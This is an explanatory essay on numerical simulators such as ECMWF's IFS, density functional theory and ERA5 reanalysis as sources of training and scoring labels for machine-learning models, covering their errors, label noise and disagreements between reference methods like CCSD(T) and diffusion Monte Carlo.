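# Numerical simulators as label sources for scientific predictions beyond human ability

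## Simulators as a source of answers no expert could work out

A numerical simulator is a computer program that uses equations and approximations to calculate how a physical system behaves. Weather services use simulators to make forecasts, and chemists use them to find the energies of molecules. More recently, researchers have also used simulator output as training data and as an answer key for machine learning. Simulators are attractive for this purpose because they can estimate answers that no expert could work out, such as the temperature in Chicago at noon five days from now, or the energy of a 100-atom molecule with its atoms in a given arrangement.

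An expert without a computer could answer the Chicago question with the average for the date, but would usually be some way off. Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, reports that temperatures in the US Midwest typically differ from the seasonal norm by about 5.9 °C, while five-day forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) typically miss by 2.74 °C. In Siberia the figures are about 7.1 °C and 4.74 °C, so the simulator helps less there. An expert has even less to go on with the molecule. It contains several hundred electrons, each repelling all the others, and nobody can solve the equation that governs them with pencil and paper. A chemist can often see that one shape is more strained than another, but cannot work out an energy from that.

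A simulator returns a number for both questions, but the number may be wrong. Anyone can check the Chicago forecast by waiting five days, whereas there may be no instrument that could measure the energy of a molecule in a contorted shape halfway through a reaction.

### From equations to a number

ECMWF's simulator, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), treats the atmosphere as a compressible fluid. It is based on the Navier-Stokes equation, which describes how fluids move, and equations for heat flow, according to ECMWF's history of its modelling. No computer can solve these equations at every point in the air, so the program divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores one value per box for temperature, wind, humidity and other variables. The boxes are stacked in columns about 9 km apart. DKRZ, the German climate computing centre, counts 6,599,680 columns at that spacing. Each column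 has 137 levels, which makes about 904 million boxes.

The program then moves the whole atmosphere forward in short steps. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) describes a configuration with 450-second steps, so a five-day forecast takes 960 of them. A person who could update one box per second would need about 27,000 years to complete those steps. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for machine-learning weather forecasts, reports that a 15-day run takes around 52 minutes on 64 machines with 128 processor cores each.

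Some weather processes are smaller than a box, such as the plumes of warm, moist air that make thunderstorms and the turbulence near the ground. The simulator handles these with stand-in formulas, which meteorologists call parametrizations. They estimate the combined effect of everything going on inside a box from the box's average values. The formula for deep storm clouds, for example, assumes that the rising air uses up the energy available to it over a set period, according to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026). The stand-in formulas take roughly 47% of the computing time of a medium-range forecast, according to an estimate in *Model structure*, a page of ECMWF's user guide. They also produce the answer to the Chicago question, because they compute the temperature two metres above the ground, which is what people mean by "the temperature".

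For the molecule, the usual simulator is density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for computing the energy of electrons in molecules and solids. Its counterpart to the weather grid is a basis, a fixed set of mathematical functions that the program combines to represent the distribution of the electrons. A larger set allows finer detail but takes more computation. (The IFS also uses a basis. It switches between its grid and a description of the atmosphere as a sum of waves, because some equations are easier to solve in that form.) To find the energy of one fixed arrangement of atoms, the program guesses a distribution of electrons, computes the electric field that this distribution would produce, computes how electrons would arrange themselves in that field, and repeats the calculation with the new distribution until the energy hardly changes. This process involves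 no time steps. It gives the energy and, with a little more computation, the force on every atom.

The computing time for a density functional theory (DFT) calculation rises with roughly the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule twice the size takes about eight times as long. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest collection of DFT calculations on molecules, with more than 140 million on structures of up to 350 atoms. The collection took 6.6 billion core-hours to compute, or about 47 hours on one processor core per calculation.

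### Where the error comes in

There are four places where a simulator's number can go wrong.

- The physical model: the equations leave something out. ECMWF's routine forecasts still use the hydrostatic approximation, which takes the pressure at any height to be simply the weight of the air above and so neglects the vertical acceleration of the air.
- The discretisation: the grid, the basis or the time step is too coarse. Kuryla, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?*, made the grid on which a DFT program does its integrals one setting coarser, and in samples from three datasets the forces on atoms typically shifted by 1 to 3 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, a common unit for such forces).
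- The stand-in formulas: a rule for unresolved processes is wrong or badly tuned. One number in the IFS governs how readily trees give off water, and Haiden reports a substantial improvement in temperature forecasts from tuning parameters of this kind.
- A solver stopped early: the program quits before its repeated passes have settled. Kuryla and colleagues found that the stopping rule behind OMat24, a large materials dataset, was too loose. The forces in an isolated system have to add up to zero, and in 65% of the structures in one part of OMat24 they missed zero by more than 1 meV/Å per atom. A stricter stopping rule cured it.

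The division is not clean, because a stand-in formula is arguably part of the physical model, and DFT's central approximation, a formula for how electrons avoid one another, could go under either heading. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (Koehler and Thuerey, 2025) gives a similar list for simulators of fluids and other continuous systems, but it omits stand-in formulas and adds linearisation, the replacement of a curved relationship by a straight one. It also notes that a user can shrink any of the errors on its list by using more computing. Simulators therefore vary in fidelity, meaning how closely they follow the physics they represent, and almost every large set of simulator answers is a compromise between fidelity and the number of cases.

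A weather forecast can also fail because the simulator starts from a slightly wrong picture of today's atmosphere. Even perfect equations would carry that error forward, and small errors in weather grow. The 2.74 °C figure for the Midwest includes errors from both the starting data and the simulator itself, and we can't tell from the figure alone how much comes from each.

Much of a simulator's error repeats from run to run, which makes it awkward for machine learning. This repeating part of the difference between simulator and reality is called simulator bias. A noisy thermometer's errors average out over a thousand readings, but a simulator with a poor rule for cold, still nights will tend to be wrong in the same direction in a thousand runs of such nights. Haiden's maps, for example, show a warm bias in Siberia when the weather turns unusually cold. Koehler and Thuerey derive the repeating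 error exactly for a much simpler problem, a substance carried along by a steady flow. The standard methods for solving it always weaken and displace each wave in the pattern by an amount that depends on the wavelength. Some error does look more like noise, and Kuryla and colleagues describe some of the numerical error in DFT forces that way, but rerunning the same program with the same settings would not remove it.

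### Three kinds of label

In machine learning, a label is the answer attached to a case, used to train or score a model. A learned model is a machine-learning model trained on labels, and an emulator is a learned model meant to imitate a simulator. The reference is whatever a prediction is scored against. The same set of labels is often used for both training and scoring, with some cases held back from training for the test.

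Scientific labels come from three sources. One is simulation alone, which produces simulator labels in the strict sense. For example, every energy in OMol25 was calculated with density functional theory (DFT) rather than measured.

Other labels are simulator output corrected by observations. ECMWF prepares the starting point of each forecast by combining a short earlier forecast with millions of observations from satellites, weather stations and other instruments. The result, called an analysis, estimates the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Applying the same procedure to past decades gives a reanalysis, and ECMWF's ERA5 is the one most used to train weather models. An analysis can stay close to what happened where observations are dense, but it relies more on the simulator where they are sparse.

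The final kind of reference is a direct measurement, such as a thermometer reading or the heat given off by a reaction in the laboratory. Direct measurements have the great advantage of being independent of the simulator under test, but they are not perfect references either. A weather station samples one spot, while a grid box in the IFS covers some 80 square kilometres and may include a lake and a hill. Haiden scores the same temperature forecasts against station readings and against the analysis at those stations, and gets different errors. Part of the difference comes from comparing a spot with a box rather than from any fault in the forecasts.

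Almost any statement about a learned model's accuracy depends on whether its predictions were compared with a simulator's results or with what actually happened, so it is safer to keep all three separate. The 2.74 °C error for the Midwest, for example, is the difference between ECMWF's forecasts and ECMWF's own analysis, so thermometer readings affect it only through the analysis. *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* (Hogg and Villar, 2024) observes that where a method simply assumes its labels are correct, "ground truth" is only another name for the training data. A paper can report a tiny error against ground truth when the ground truth is a DFT calculation with a loose stopping rule.

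### What the labels are for

The most common reason for wanting simulator labels is speed. Running millions of DFT calculations and training a model on them takes a lot of computing, but the trained model can then give approximate answers with a small fraction of the computing DFT would need. Levine and colleagues intend such models for searching very large numbers of candidate molecules and for running simulations too long or too big for DFT. Hogg and Villar write that current cosmology experiments could easily use up the entire scientific computing capacity of the United States if they ran all the simulations they needed, and that emulators make some otherwise impossible projects possible.

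Learned weather models have gone beyond imitating simulators. ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its own learned model, AIFS, in 2025. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of the IFS for most variables, even though it works on a 31 km grid and the IFS on a 9 km one. The kind of label probably accounts for a good part of this result, because AIFS learned from analyses, which observations had already brought closer to the real weather. A model trained only on IFS forecasts would not have had that help.

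Simulator labels also make it possible to score a model on problems where people cannot judge the answer. Nobody can tell by looking that a predicted energy for a 200-atom fragment of protein is slightly off. Levine and colleagues therefore kept whole regions of chemistry out of training, including 50 pairings of a metal with a particular chemical group and all proteins containing metals, and scored the trained models on those against DFT. One of their tests starts from crystal structures determined in the laboratory. This partly ties the positions of the atoms to experiment, but the energies and forces the models are scored against are still DFT results.

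The quality of the labels limits what a model's score can show. The best general-purpose models of molecular forces now differ from their DFT labels by about 10 meV/Å, and Kuryla and colleagues argue that numerical errors in the labels should be 1 meV/Å or less to keep the comparison reliable. Even labels with no numerical errors would still differ from the true forces, because DFT is itself an approximation.

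Simulators are also useful in research on AI in general. People can reliably label only the problems they can solve or check themselves, and they increasingly want models to handle problems beyond those. Researchers use easy-to-hard or weak-to-strong experiments to study whether a model trained on cases people can label also does well on cases they cannot. Scoring the hard cases requires answers, and a simulator can provide them, or at least something to compare the model's predictions with. For example, an experimenter could train a model on small molecules whose energies a chemist can estimate from tables of bond strengths, then score it on molecules of 300 atoms, using DFT labels that the model never saw in training.

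## How quantum chemistry calculations label molecules and materials

Many of OMol25's labels start from a measured crystal structure of a protein with a small molecule bound inside it. Levine and colleagues cut out the molecule and the pocket of protein around it, add hydrogen atoms and cap the cut ends. They then run a short simulation of the atoms' motion, which takes little compute, and save some of the frames. Each frame lists the atoms' elements and positions. Together with the total charge and spin, that list fully specifies the problem for a quantum chemistry program.

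The program, in this case ORCA, holds the nuclei still and uses DFT's guess-and-repeat loop to find how the electrons are distributed. This gives a total energy $E$. The force on each atom is minus the slope of that energy with respect to the atom's position, $\mathbf{F}_i = -\partial E/\partial \mathbf{r}_i$. A fragment of 50 atoms, OMol25's average size, gets one energy and 150 force components. If the energy and forces pass some quality checks, they go into the dataset as the fragment's label.

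A machine-learned force field predicts energies and forces from atomic positions, and it is trained on both. In *Evaluation of the MACE Force Field Architecture*, Kovács, Batatia and colleagues (2023) describe the usual loss function, a sum of the squared energy error per atom and the squared error in every force component, with adjustable weights. They weight the forces more heavily for about the first 60% of training and the energies after that. A model can learn very accurately how each molecule's energy changes as its atoms move and still get the energy differences between molecules wrong.

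### What DFT replaces

The exact answer would come from solving the Schrödinger equation. Its solution, the wavefunction, depends on the positions of all the electrons at once, which means 300 coordinates for 100 electrons. With ten grid points per coordinate, a table of the wavefunction would need 10³⁰⁰ entries. According to *Understanding Discrepancies of Wavefunction Theories for Large Molecules* (Schäfer, Irmler and colleagues, 2024), an exact solution remains impossible for more than a few atoms.

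DFT replaces the wavefunction with the electron density $n(\mathbf{r})$, the average amount of electron at each point in space. The density has three coordinates however many electrons there are, so the same table would have 1,000 entries. Hohenberg and Kohn proved in 1964 that the density is enough in principle to fix the lowest energy. In practice, programs split the energy into four parts:

$$E[n] = T_s[n] + \int v(\mathbf{r})\,n(\mathbf{r})\,d\mathbf{r} + E_H[n] + E_{xc}[n]$$

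The first term is the kinetic energy of hypothetical electrons that don't interact with one another but have the same density as the real ones. The integral is the electrons' attraction to the nuclei, and $E_H$ is the repulsion of the density with itself, as if it were a smooth cloud of charge. Programs can compute these three terms as precisely as computing time allows. The last term, the exchange-correlation energy, covers everything else about how electrons avoid one another, and nobody knows its exact formula.

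A functional is a rule that takes a whole function, here the density, and returns a single number. Chemists use "choosing a functional" to mean choosing one of the many proposed formulas for $E_{xc}$. PBE, the standard choice for solids, uses the density and its gradient at each point. Later functionals such as SCAN also use information about the electrons' kinetic energy. Hybrid functionals mix in some exchange energy computed from the individual electron orbitals, which takes more computation.

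Each functional has its own weaknesses. Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues (2024), in *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models*, warn that PBE often handles the strong repulsion between electrons in the d and f orbitals of metals poorly. The usual correction, PBE+U, adds an energy term for those orbitals. OMat24 applies it only to oxides and fluorides that contain any of eight metals, including iron and nickel. Iron oxide is therefore labeled with PBE+U and an iron alloy with PBE, and comparing their energies requires further fitted corrections to bring them onto one scale. The choice of functional mostly determines where the errors occur, and a model trained on the labels also learns those errors.

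### The ladder of methods

Chemists often rank their methods by accuracy, with more accurate methods requiring more computation. The target for useful predictions is "chemical accuracy", an error of 1 kcal/mol, or about 43 meV, for the whole molecule. For a molecule of 50 atoms, that is less than 1 meV per atom.

Above DFT the methods return to the wavefunction. Coupled cluster theory starts from the Hartree-Fock approximation $\Psi_0$, in which each electron feels only the average of the others, and corrects it by mixing in arrangements where electrons have jumped to higher orbitals:

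$$\Psi = e^{T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots}\,\Psi_0$$

Here $T_1$ covers single jumps, $T_2$ double jumps, and so on. CCSD includes only single and double jumps. CCSD(T), which chemists often call the gold standard, adds an estimate of the triples from perturbation theory. CCSDT solves for the triples, and CCSDT(Q) adds an estimate of the quadruples.

Diffusion Monte Carlo (DMC) takes a different route. It starts from a trial wavefunction $\Psi_T$ and repeatedly applies an operator that damps each component faster the higher its energy, so that in the end only the lowest-energy state is left:

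$$\Psi = \lim_{\tau\to\infty} e^{-\tau(H - E_T)}\,\Psi_T$$

The program does this with a large population of random walkers, so its results carry statistical noise. Random walkers also handle electron wavefunctions badly, because these have both positive and negative regions. The standard remedy is to fix in advance the surface where the wavefunction crosses zero, called the nodal surface. The accuracy of the result depends on this surface, which usually comes from a DFT or Hartree-Fock calculation.

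| Method | Cost when the system doubles in size | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| PBE | about 8 times | around 100 meV per atom in formation energies of solids |
| Hybrid functionals | 8 to 16 times | 1 to 3 kcal/mol in reaction energies of small molecules |
| Double hybrids (hybrids plus a perturbation-theory term) | about 32 times | somewhat lower than hybrids |
| CCSD(T) | 128 times | a few tenths of a kcal/mol below about 50 atoms |
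| CCSDT(Q) | about 512 times | lower still, where anyone can afford it |
| DMC | 8 to 16 times, from a much higher start | a few tenths of a kcal/mol below about 50 atoms, plus noise |

The DFT errors in the table are rules of thumb and vary a lot with the problem. The figure for CCSD(T) and DMC comes from *Interactions between Large Molecules* (Al-Hamdani, Nagy and colleagues, 2020) and refers to the binding strength of relatively small systems.

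Nearly all large training sets stop at DFT because methods beyond it take far more computing time. A standard DMC calculation of how strongly two acetic acid molecules (16 atoms in total) bind took 420,000 core-hours, according to figures quoted from earlier work in *Assessing the impact of nodal surface optimization in fixed-node diffusion Monte Carlo* (Nakano, Shi and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, the 6.6 billion core-hours used to produce OMol25's 140 million DFT results would have produced about 16,000 DMC results.

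### The training sets

OMol25 uses ωB97M-V, a hybrid DFT functional that Levine and colleagues chose because comparisons have consistently put it at or near the top for accuracy. Only double hybrids have consistently done better, and they would have taken too much compute. The dataset spans the first 83 elements and total charges from −10 to +10. By number of atoms, electrolytes (ions and their solvents, as in batteries) make up the largest share, ahead of recomputed older datasets, biomolecules and metal complexes. The older datasets had to be recomputed because they used a variety of functionals, and combining them unchanged would have given the same molecule different energies in the training data.

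OMat24 is the largest open dataset for solids, with 118 million structures of 1 to 100 atoms, most with fewer than 20. Barroso-Luque and colleagues started from a database of relaxed crystal structures and disturbed them, either by displacing the atoms at random or by running short simulations at temperatures up to 3,000 K. They calculated the labels with the PBE or PBE+U functional. The dataset contains only bulk crystals, without surfaces or isolated defects.

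OMat24 includes disturbed crystals because models trained only on MPtrj, an older dataset, tend to underestimate energies and forces when atoms are far from rest. MPtrj has about 1.6 million structures from the Materials Project, a public database of PBE and PBE+U calculations, and most are frames from runs in which the program moved atoms towards their resting positions. Models trained on OMat24 underestimate energies and forces much less, or not at all. MPtrj also has no structure with more than nine different elements, according to *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025), which tests such models against laboratory measurements.

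Two datasets that use the same functional can still give different labels. Barroso-Luque and colleagues computed the formation energies of 423 compounds with OMat24's settings and compared them with the Materials Project's values. The average difference was 13.5 meV per atom, mostly because of updated approximations for the inner electrons. Differences above 50 meV occurred mainly in magnetic compounds. OMat24 starts every calculation with all the magnetic moments pointing the same way, and the loop can settle on that arrangement even when an alternating pattern has lower energy. The 13.5 meV average difference is almost as large as the error of the best OMat24-trained model in the same paper, which is 18 meV per atom relative to DFT on a standard test of crystal stability.

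### Noise in the labels

Kuryla and colleagues measured how far published forces on molecules are from properly converged ones. The team drew 1,000 random structures from each of four datasets and recomputed the forces with the same functional and basis but stricter numerical settings. The typical (root-mean-square) differences per force component were:

- 33.2 meV/Å in the large-basis part of ANI-1x
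- 26.9 meV/Å in Transition1x, falling to 4.01 without a small number of outliers
- 4.80 meV/Å in AIMNet2
- 1.73 meV/Å in SPICE.

A model that predicted the converged forces perfectly would still have an error of about 33 meV/Å against the ANI-1x labels, more than three times the gap between the best force fields and their labels. The larger basis in ANI-1x was meant to give better labels, but the forces add up to zero, as they should, only in the small-basis part. Much of the problem in ANI-1x, Transition1x and AIMNet2 came from an approximation that older versions of ORCA used to compute electron repulsion. Turning it off eliminated the nonzero net forces.

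Adding up the forces on all the atoms is a useful test, but errors can cancel. OMol25's net forces are zero to within numerical precision. The dataset was made with a newer version of ORCA, in which the same shortcut no longer produces net forces, but Kuryla and colleagues found that the shortcut still shifts individual forces by up to several meV/Å. SPICE's errors are small on average, but among its structures with the largest net forces, some force components are off by tens of thousands of meV/Å, often in molecules containing bromine or iodine.

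It is less clear how much this harms a model. Barroso-Luque and colleagues reply that models trained on the affected parts of OMat24 still perform well against stricter calculations. This is plausible if the errors are scattered enough to average out over millions of examples. Kuryla and colleagues accept that a model may tolerate noisy training data, but they worry more about noisy test data. The known remedy for both is to run the calculations with tighter settings, which takes more computation.

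### When the two best methods differ

The most accurate methods can disagree, and no setting fixes this. Al-Hamdani and colleagues used two of them, CCSD(T) and DMC, to compute how strongly the parts of eight large complexes attract each other. Each complex has between 48 and 132 atoms, and weak forces rather than chemical bonds hold its parts together. After allowing for error bars, the results agreed to within 0.5 kcal/mol for five complexes but not for the other three. The largest difference was for a buckyball (a cage of 60 carbon atoms) inside a molecular ring, where CCSD(T) gave −41.7 ± 1.7 kcal/mol and DMC gave −31.1 ± 0.7. The gap between the error bars is 8.3 kcal/mol, which changes the predicted binding constant at room temperature by a factor of about a million.

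The methods agreed on a 112-atom pair of long hydrocarbon chains but disagreed on a 72-atom pair of coronene molecules, flat discs of seven fused carbon rings, so size alone does not explain the disagreement. Coronene's electrons shift easily when another charge comes near, a property called polarisability, and Schäfer and colleagues argue that this causes the error in CCSD(T). Its approximation for the triples leaves out a term for electrons screening one another's repulsion. The term hardly matters in small molecules, but leaving it out makes the calculated attraction between highly polarisable molecules too strong, and in a metal the CCSD(T) energy would diverge.

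They put the term back, called the result CCSD(cT), and found that it came much closer to DMC. They also ran CCSD(T) on the coronene pair without the approximations for distant electrons that Al-Hamdani and colleagues had needed. The energy was nearly the same, so those approximations did not cause the disagreement with DMC. The buckyball complex was too big for a direct CCSD(cT) calculation, so they estimated its energy from a trend across smaller complexes. The estimate of −35.6 ± 2.0 kcal/mol closes more than half of the gap between CCSD(T) and DMC.

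Schäfer and colleagues say that they have "unequivocally" found the source of the discrepancy. Fishman, Martin and Boese (2026), in *Intermolecular Interactions of Large Systems*, give reason to doubt that it is the whole story. Their compilation for the coronene pair, converted here to kcal/mol, shows what happens further up the ladder. (MP2 is a cheaper method from perturbation theory.)

| Method | Interaction energy of the coronene pair (kcal/mol) |
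|---|---|
| MP2 | −38.5 |
| CCSD | −13.2 |
| CCSD(T) | −20.7 ± 0.2 |
| CCSD(cT) | −19.3 ± 0.5 |
| CCSDT (estimate) | −18.9 ± 0.4 |
| CCSDT(Q) (estimate) | −19.9 ± 0.3 |
| DMC | −18.1 ± 0.8 |

CCSD(cT) approximates CCSDT and gives a similar energy. But adding quadruple excitations moves the energy back towards CCSD(T), so part of the match between CCSD(cT) and DMC may be coincidence. Fishman and colleagues conclude that CCSD(T) binds too strongly, by about 0.8 kcal/mol here, and that most of the remaining difference from DMC is probably due to error in DMC. They estimated their CCSDT(Q) value indirectly, by taking the correction from a pair of hexacene molecules (six rings in a row) and scaling it by the ratio between the two systems of a correction that takes less computation. That ratio was nearly one.

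If DMC is at fault, the error probably comes from the nodal surface, and for hydrogen bonds the evidence points to it. *Systematic discrepancies between reference methods for non-covalent interactions within the S66 dataset* (2024) compared DMC with CCSD(T) on 66 medium-sized complexes and found that DMC binds too strongly where electrostatic attraction dominates and too weakly where dispersion does. (Dispersion is the attraction between fluctuating electron clouds, which holds the coronene pair together.) *Nodal error behind discrepancies between coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo* (2025) traced the problem in hydrogen-bonded systems to the nodal surface. Nakano and colleagues then tried a less computationally demanding way of improving the nodal surface on 12 complexes. For the acetic acid pair, the DMC energy moved from −20.29 to −19.74 kcal/mol, more than halfway to the CCSD(T)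 value of −19.39.

The same improvement barely changed the results for complexes bound by dispersion. The interaction energy of two benzene molecules went from −2.40 to −2.33, slightly further from CCSD(T)'s −2.70. This counts against Fishman and colleagues' explanation, but not decisively, because Nakano and colleagues could adjust the nodes only in a restricted way and worked with much smaller molecules than coronene. The question was still open in November 2026, when *Brueckner Orbitals in Local Pair Natural Orbital Coupled-Cluster Theory* (2026) called it an "ongoing controversy". Most likely, CCSD(T) overbinds large polarisable complexes somewhat and standard DMC has errors of its own, but how much each contributes to the disagreement is unsettled.

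Experiments can't yet settle the question, as they normally would. Chemists have measured how readily the buckyball complex forms in liquid benzene, but converting that measurement to the binding energy of two isolated, motionless molecules requires subtracting the effects of heat and solvent. For similar complexes, the uncertainty has been as large as a few kcal/mol. Theorists therefore have to rely on evidence from the calculations themselves. A DMC calculation with better nodes gives a lower total energy, which is guaranteed to be closer to the true value. But a binding energy is a difference between total energies, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

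Until someone resolves the disagreement between CCSD(T) and DMC, the error bars on such labels are misleading. The ±1.7 and ±0.7 on the buckyball complex mostly reflect statistical noise and how well each calculation converged, and they leave out the error from the approximations that define each method. A label that included the disagreement would be a range from about −31 to −42 kcal/mol. Choosing one end as the reference also determines which faster methods look most accurate. Al-Hamdani and colleagues show this with two versions of one hybrid functional that differ only in the add-on for dispersion. Across the eight complexes, the D4 version stays close to CCSD(T), while the MBD version stays close to DMC. A chemist who had only one of the two references would confidently recommend the add-on that matched it.

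The same difficulty affects training sets labelled with density functionals, because chemists judge functionals against coupled cluster and DMC. The largest structures in OMol25 have more than twice as many atoms as the buckyball complex. No reference calculation is yet accurate enough to determine the error in the ωB97M-V labels of the highly polarisable ones.

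## How weather reanalysis combines a simulator with observations

Meteorologists receive millions of measurements a day, and the labels they train models on already include them, whereas chemists have no measurements good enough to correct the energy labels of large molecules. ERA5, the usual source of the weather labels, describes the weather for every hour from 1 January 1940 to about five days ago, on a 31 km grid with 137 levels, according to ECMWF's summary of the dataset. To make it, ECMWF took the version of its simulator that produced its daily forecasts for most of 2016, ran it over the whole period and corrected it with observations twice a day.

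### One 12-hour cycle

The corrections work in 12-hour windows, from 09:00 to 21:00 and from 21:00 to 09:00 Universal Time (UTC). Hersbach, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *The ERA5 global reanalysis*, describe the procedure. For the window that opens at 21:00, it goes roughly like this:

1. The simulator makes a short forecast, which meteorologists call the background. It starts from the finished analysis for 18:00, late in the previous window, and runs until 09:00 the next morning.
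2. ECMWF collects the observations from the 12 hours of the window. It leaves out instruments with known faults and readings that are implausibly far from the background.
3. The program computes what each instrument would have recorded if the background were right. For a satellite, this means computing how much radiation the simulated air would send up to it.
4. The program adjusts the state of the atmosphere at 21:00, reruns the simulator across the window and compares again, looking for the best compromise between background and observations. The hourly states along the final run become ERA5's record of that night.

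The method in the last step is four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var (the fourth dimension is time). It looks for the starting state $x$ that minimises a cost function. Without a term that ERA5 adds to correct biased instruments, the function is:

$$J(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_b)^T B^{-1}(x-x_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(y-H(x)\big)^T R^{-1}\big(y-H(x)\big)$$

The first term grows as $x$ moves away from $x_b$, the background at the start of the window. The second grows as the simulated readings $H(x)$ move away from the actual observations $y$. The matrices $B$ and $R$ contain the expected errors of the background and the observations, so a departure from a reliable source adds more to the sum than an equal departure from an unreliable one. $B$ also describes how background errors at different places are correlated. If the background is too warm at one spot, it is probably too warm 50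 km away, so one balloon reading can correct the background across the surrounding area.

$H$ includes a run of the simulator from the start of the window to the time of each observation. This lets 4D-Var estimate quantities that no instrument measured. For example, a satellite may record a patch of moist air in one place and later in another without measuring any wind, but the simulator will carry the patch from the first place to the second only if the starting state has roughly the right wind. Because of this run, the simulator's equations also affect how every observation changes the record.

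### A weighted average

With one variable and one observation, the cost function gives a weighted average. Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast*, give the error sizes that ERA5 assumes for the temperature two metres above the ground: 1.5 K for the background and 2 K for a station reading. Suppose the background is 20 °C and a station reads 22.5 °C. Then

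$$J(x) = \frac{(x-20)^2}{2\times 1.5^2} + \frac{(x-22.5)^2}{2\times 2^2}$$

and setting the slope to zero gives

$$x_a = 20 + w\,(22.5-20), \qquad w = \frac{1.5^2}{1.5^2+2^2} = 0.36$$

The analysis is 20.9 °C. It has a typical error of 1.2 K, smaller than that of either the background or the station. (ERA5 actually handles this variable in a separate step outside 4D-Var, with a weighted sum over the 50 nearest stations.)

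The 1.2 K figure depends on strong assumptions. *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (Bracco, Brajart and colleagues, 2024) lists linearity, bell-shaped errors and known error statistics. The errors must also average to zero, and a biased simulator's errors don't. If the background in some valley is always 1 K too warm, an accurate station removes 0.36 K of that and leaves the label 0.64 K too warm.

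### How much the observations determine

ERA5 took in about 0.75 million observations a day in 1979 and about 24 million a day by January 2019, mostly because of new satellites. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) trained a learned weather model on a copy of ERA5 that has about 236 million numbers for each moment. To determine them, ERA5 had fewer than 400,000 observations per 12-hour window in 1979 and about 12 million in 2019. Neighbouring numbers are closely related, so the shortage is less severe than these figures suggest, but the simulator still fills in much of the record, and more of it in the early years.

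How much the simulator fills in also depends on the variable. *WeatherBench 2* rates ERA5 as good for large-scale pressure patterns and for temperature and wind well above the ground, but less reliable near the surface, where observations are sparse and small-scale physics matters more. According to Hersbach and colleagues, ERA5 does not use station measurements of wind over land, and it does not correct the two-metre temperature over the sea, so the value there is the background's.

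Rainfall in ERA5 comes mostly from the simulator, because ERA5 takes its amounts from short forecasts and not from the analysis. The figure for midnight UTC, for example, comes from a forecast that started at 18:00 the evening before, according to the University of Bergen's *ERA5 reanalysis data*. Observations still affect rainfall indirectly, through the humidity and wind at the start of the forecast. The only direct rain measurements that go into ERA5 are combined radar and rain-gauge data from the United States, starting in 2009. On average over the globe, ERA5's monthly rainfall has a correlation of 77% with a separate record, GPCP, up from 67% for ECMWF's previous reanalysis. Lam and colleagues left rainfall out of their scoring because ERA5's rainfall has known biases.

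### Later observations in the label

Lam and colleagues' GraphCast model takes two ERA5 states six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. For longer forecasts, it uses its own predictions as input. During training, the label for each prediction is the ERA5 state for that time.

The states at midnight and 06:00 UTC belong to the same assimilation window and lie on the same run of the simulator, so a model that learns the step between them learns to imitate the simulator. The step from 06:00 to 12:00 crosses the window boundary at 09:00. The 12:00 state reflects observations made between 09:00 and 21:00, none of which went into the 06:00 state. *WeatherBench 2* points out that the model then has to learn the effect of the assimilation as well, which is harder. As a result, the scores of learned models zigzag every six hours. *FlowCast-ODE* (2025) reports sudden increases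 in forecast error at the same boundaries. *GenCast* (2023) uses a 12-hour step so that the label always comes from the next window.

These later observations give a learned model a way to become more accurate than the simulator. Leaving aside some details of timing, the label one window ahead is

$$x_a(t+12\text{ h}) = M\big(x_a(t)\big) + d$$

where $M$ is the simulator's forecast from the current analysis and $d$ is the correction that the new observations make to it. A model that minimises squared error learns the average label for each kind of starting state, which is the simulator's forecast plus the average correction. Random corrections average out to nothing. If the simulator repeatedly makes the same mistake in the same kind of weather, though, the corrections lean the other way, and the model can learn them.

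A toy example, using the weight of 0.36 from before, gives an idea of the possible gain. Suppose the true temperature in a valley stays at 20 °C, the station there is unbiased, and the simulator wrongly warms the valley by 0.5 K every 12 hours. After enough cycles the record settles at 20.9 °C. From there the background drifts up to 21.4 °C, and the station reading pulls it back down to 20.9 °C. Three five-day forecasts that start from this record would come out as follows:

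- The simulator forecasts 25.9 °C.
- A model trained on the record forecasts 20.9 °C, because in the record 20.9 °C always follows 20.9 °C.
- A model trained on the simulator's own forecasts learns the false warming and forecasts 25.9 °C.

The model trained on the record is still 0.9 K too warm because all its labels contain that error, but it does not have the drift. When the labels come only from the simulator, $d$ is always zero, so training on them cannot improve on the simulator in this way. Any advantage over the simulator would have to come from something other than the labels, such as the structure of the learned model.

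Some researchers train models directly on the corrections. *Batched NN 4D-Var* (2026) describes a neural network that takes an analysis as input and predicts the correction one window later. The prediction then adjusts the IFS at every time step. This method's main weakness is that it spreads the correction evenly over the steps, while real errors grow unevenly.

In *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model*, Elliott, Arcomano and colleagues (2025) tested the idea against a known truth by treating ERA5 as the true weather and generating noisy observations from it. They assimilated about 30 years of these observations with SPEEDY, a crude research simulator with a grid spacing of about 300 km and eight vertical levels. They then trained a hybrid of SPEEDY and a machine-learning component on the resulting analyses. Over a test year, the hybrid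 gave better analyses and forecasts than SPEEDY alone, even though SPEEDY had helped to make all its labels.

Another hybrid, trained on the true states for comparison, gave clearly better analyses. After the first one to three days, though, its forecasts tended to be less accurate than those of the hybrid trained on imperfect analyses, partly because the latter's forecasts gradually became smoother. Smoothing lowers the average error but makes the forecast weather less realistic.

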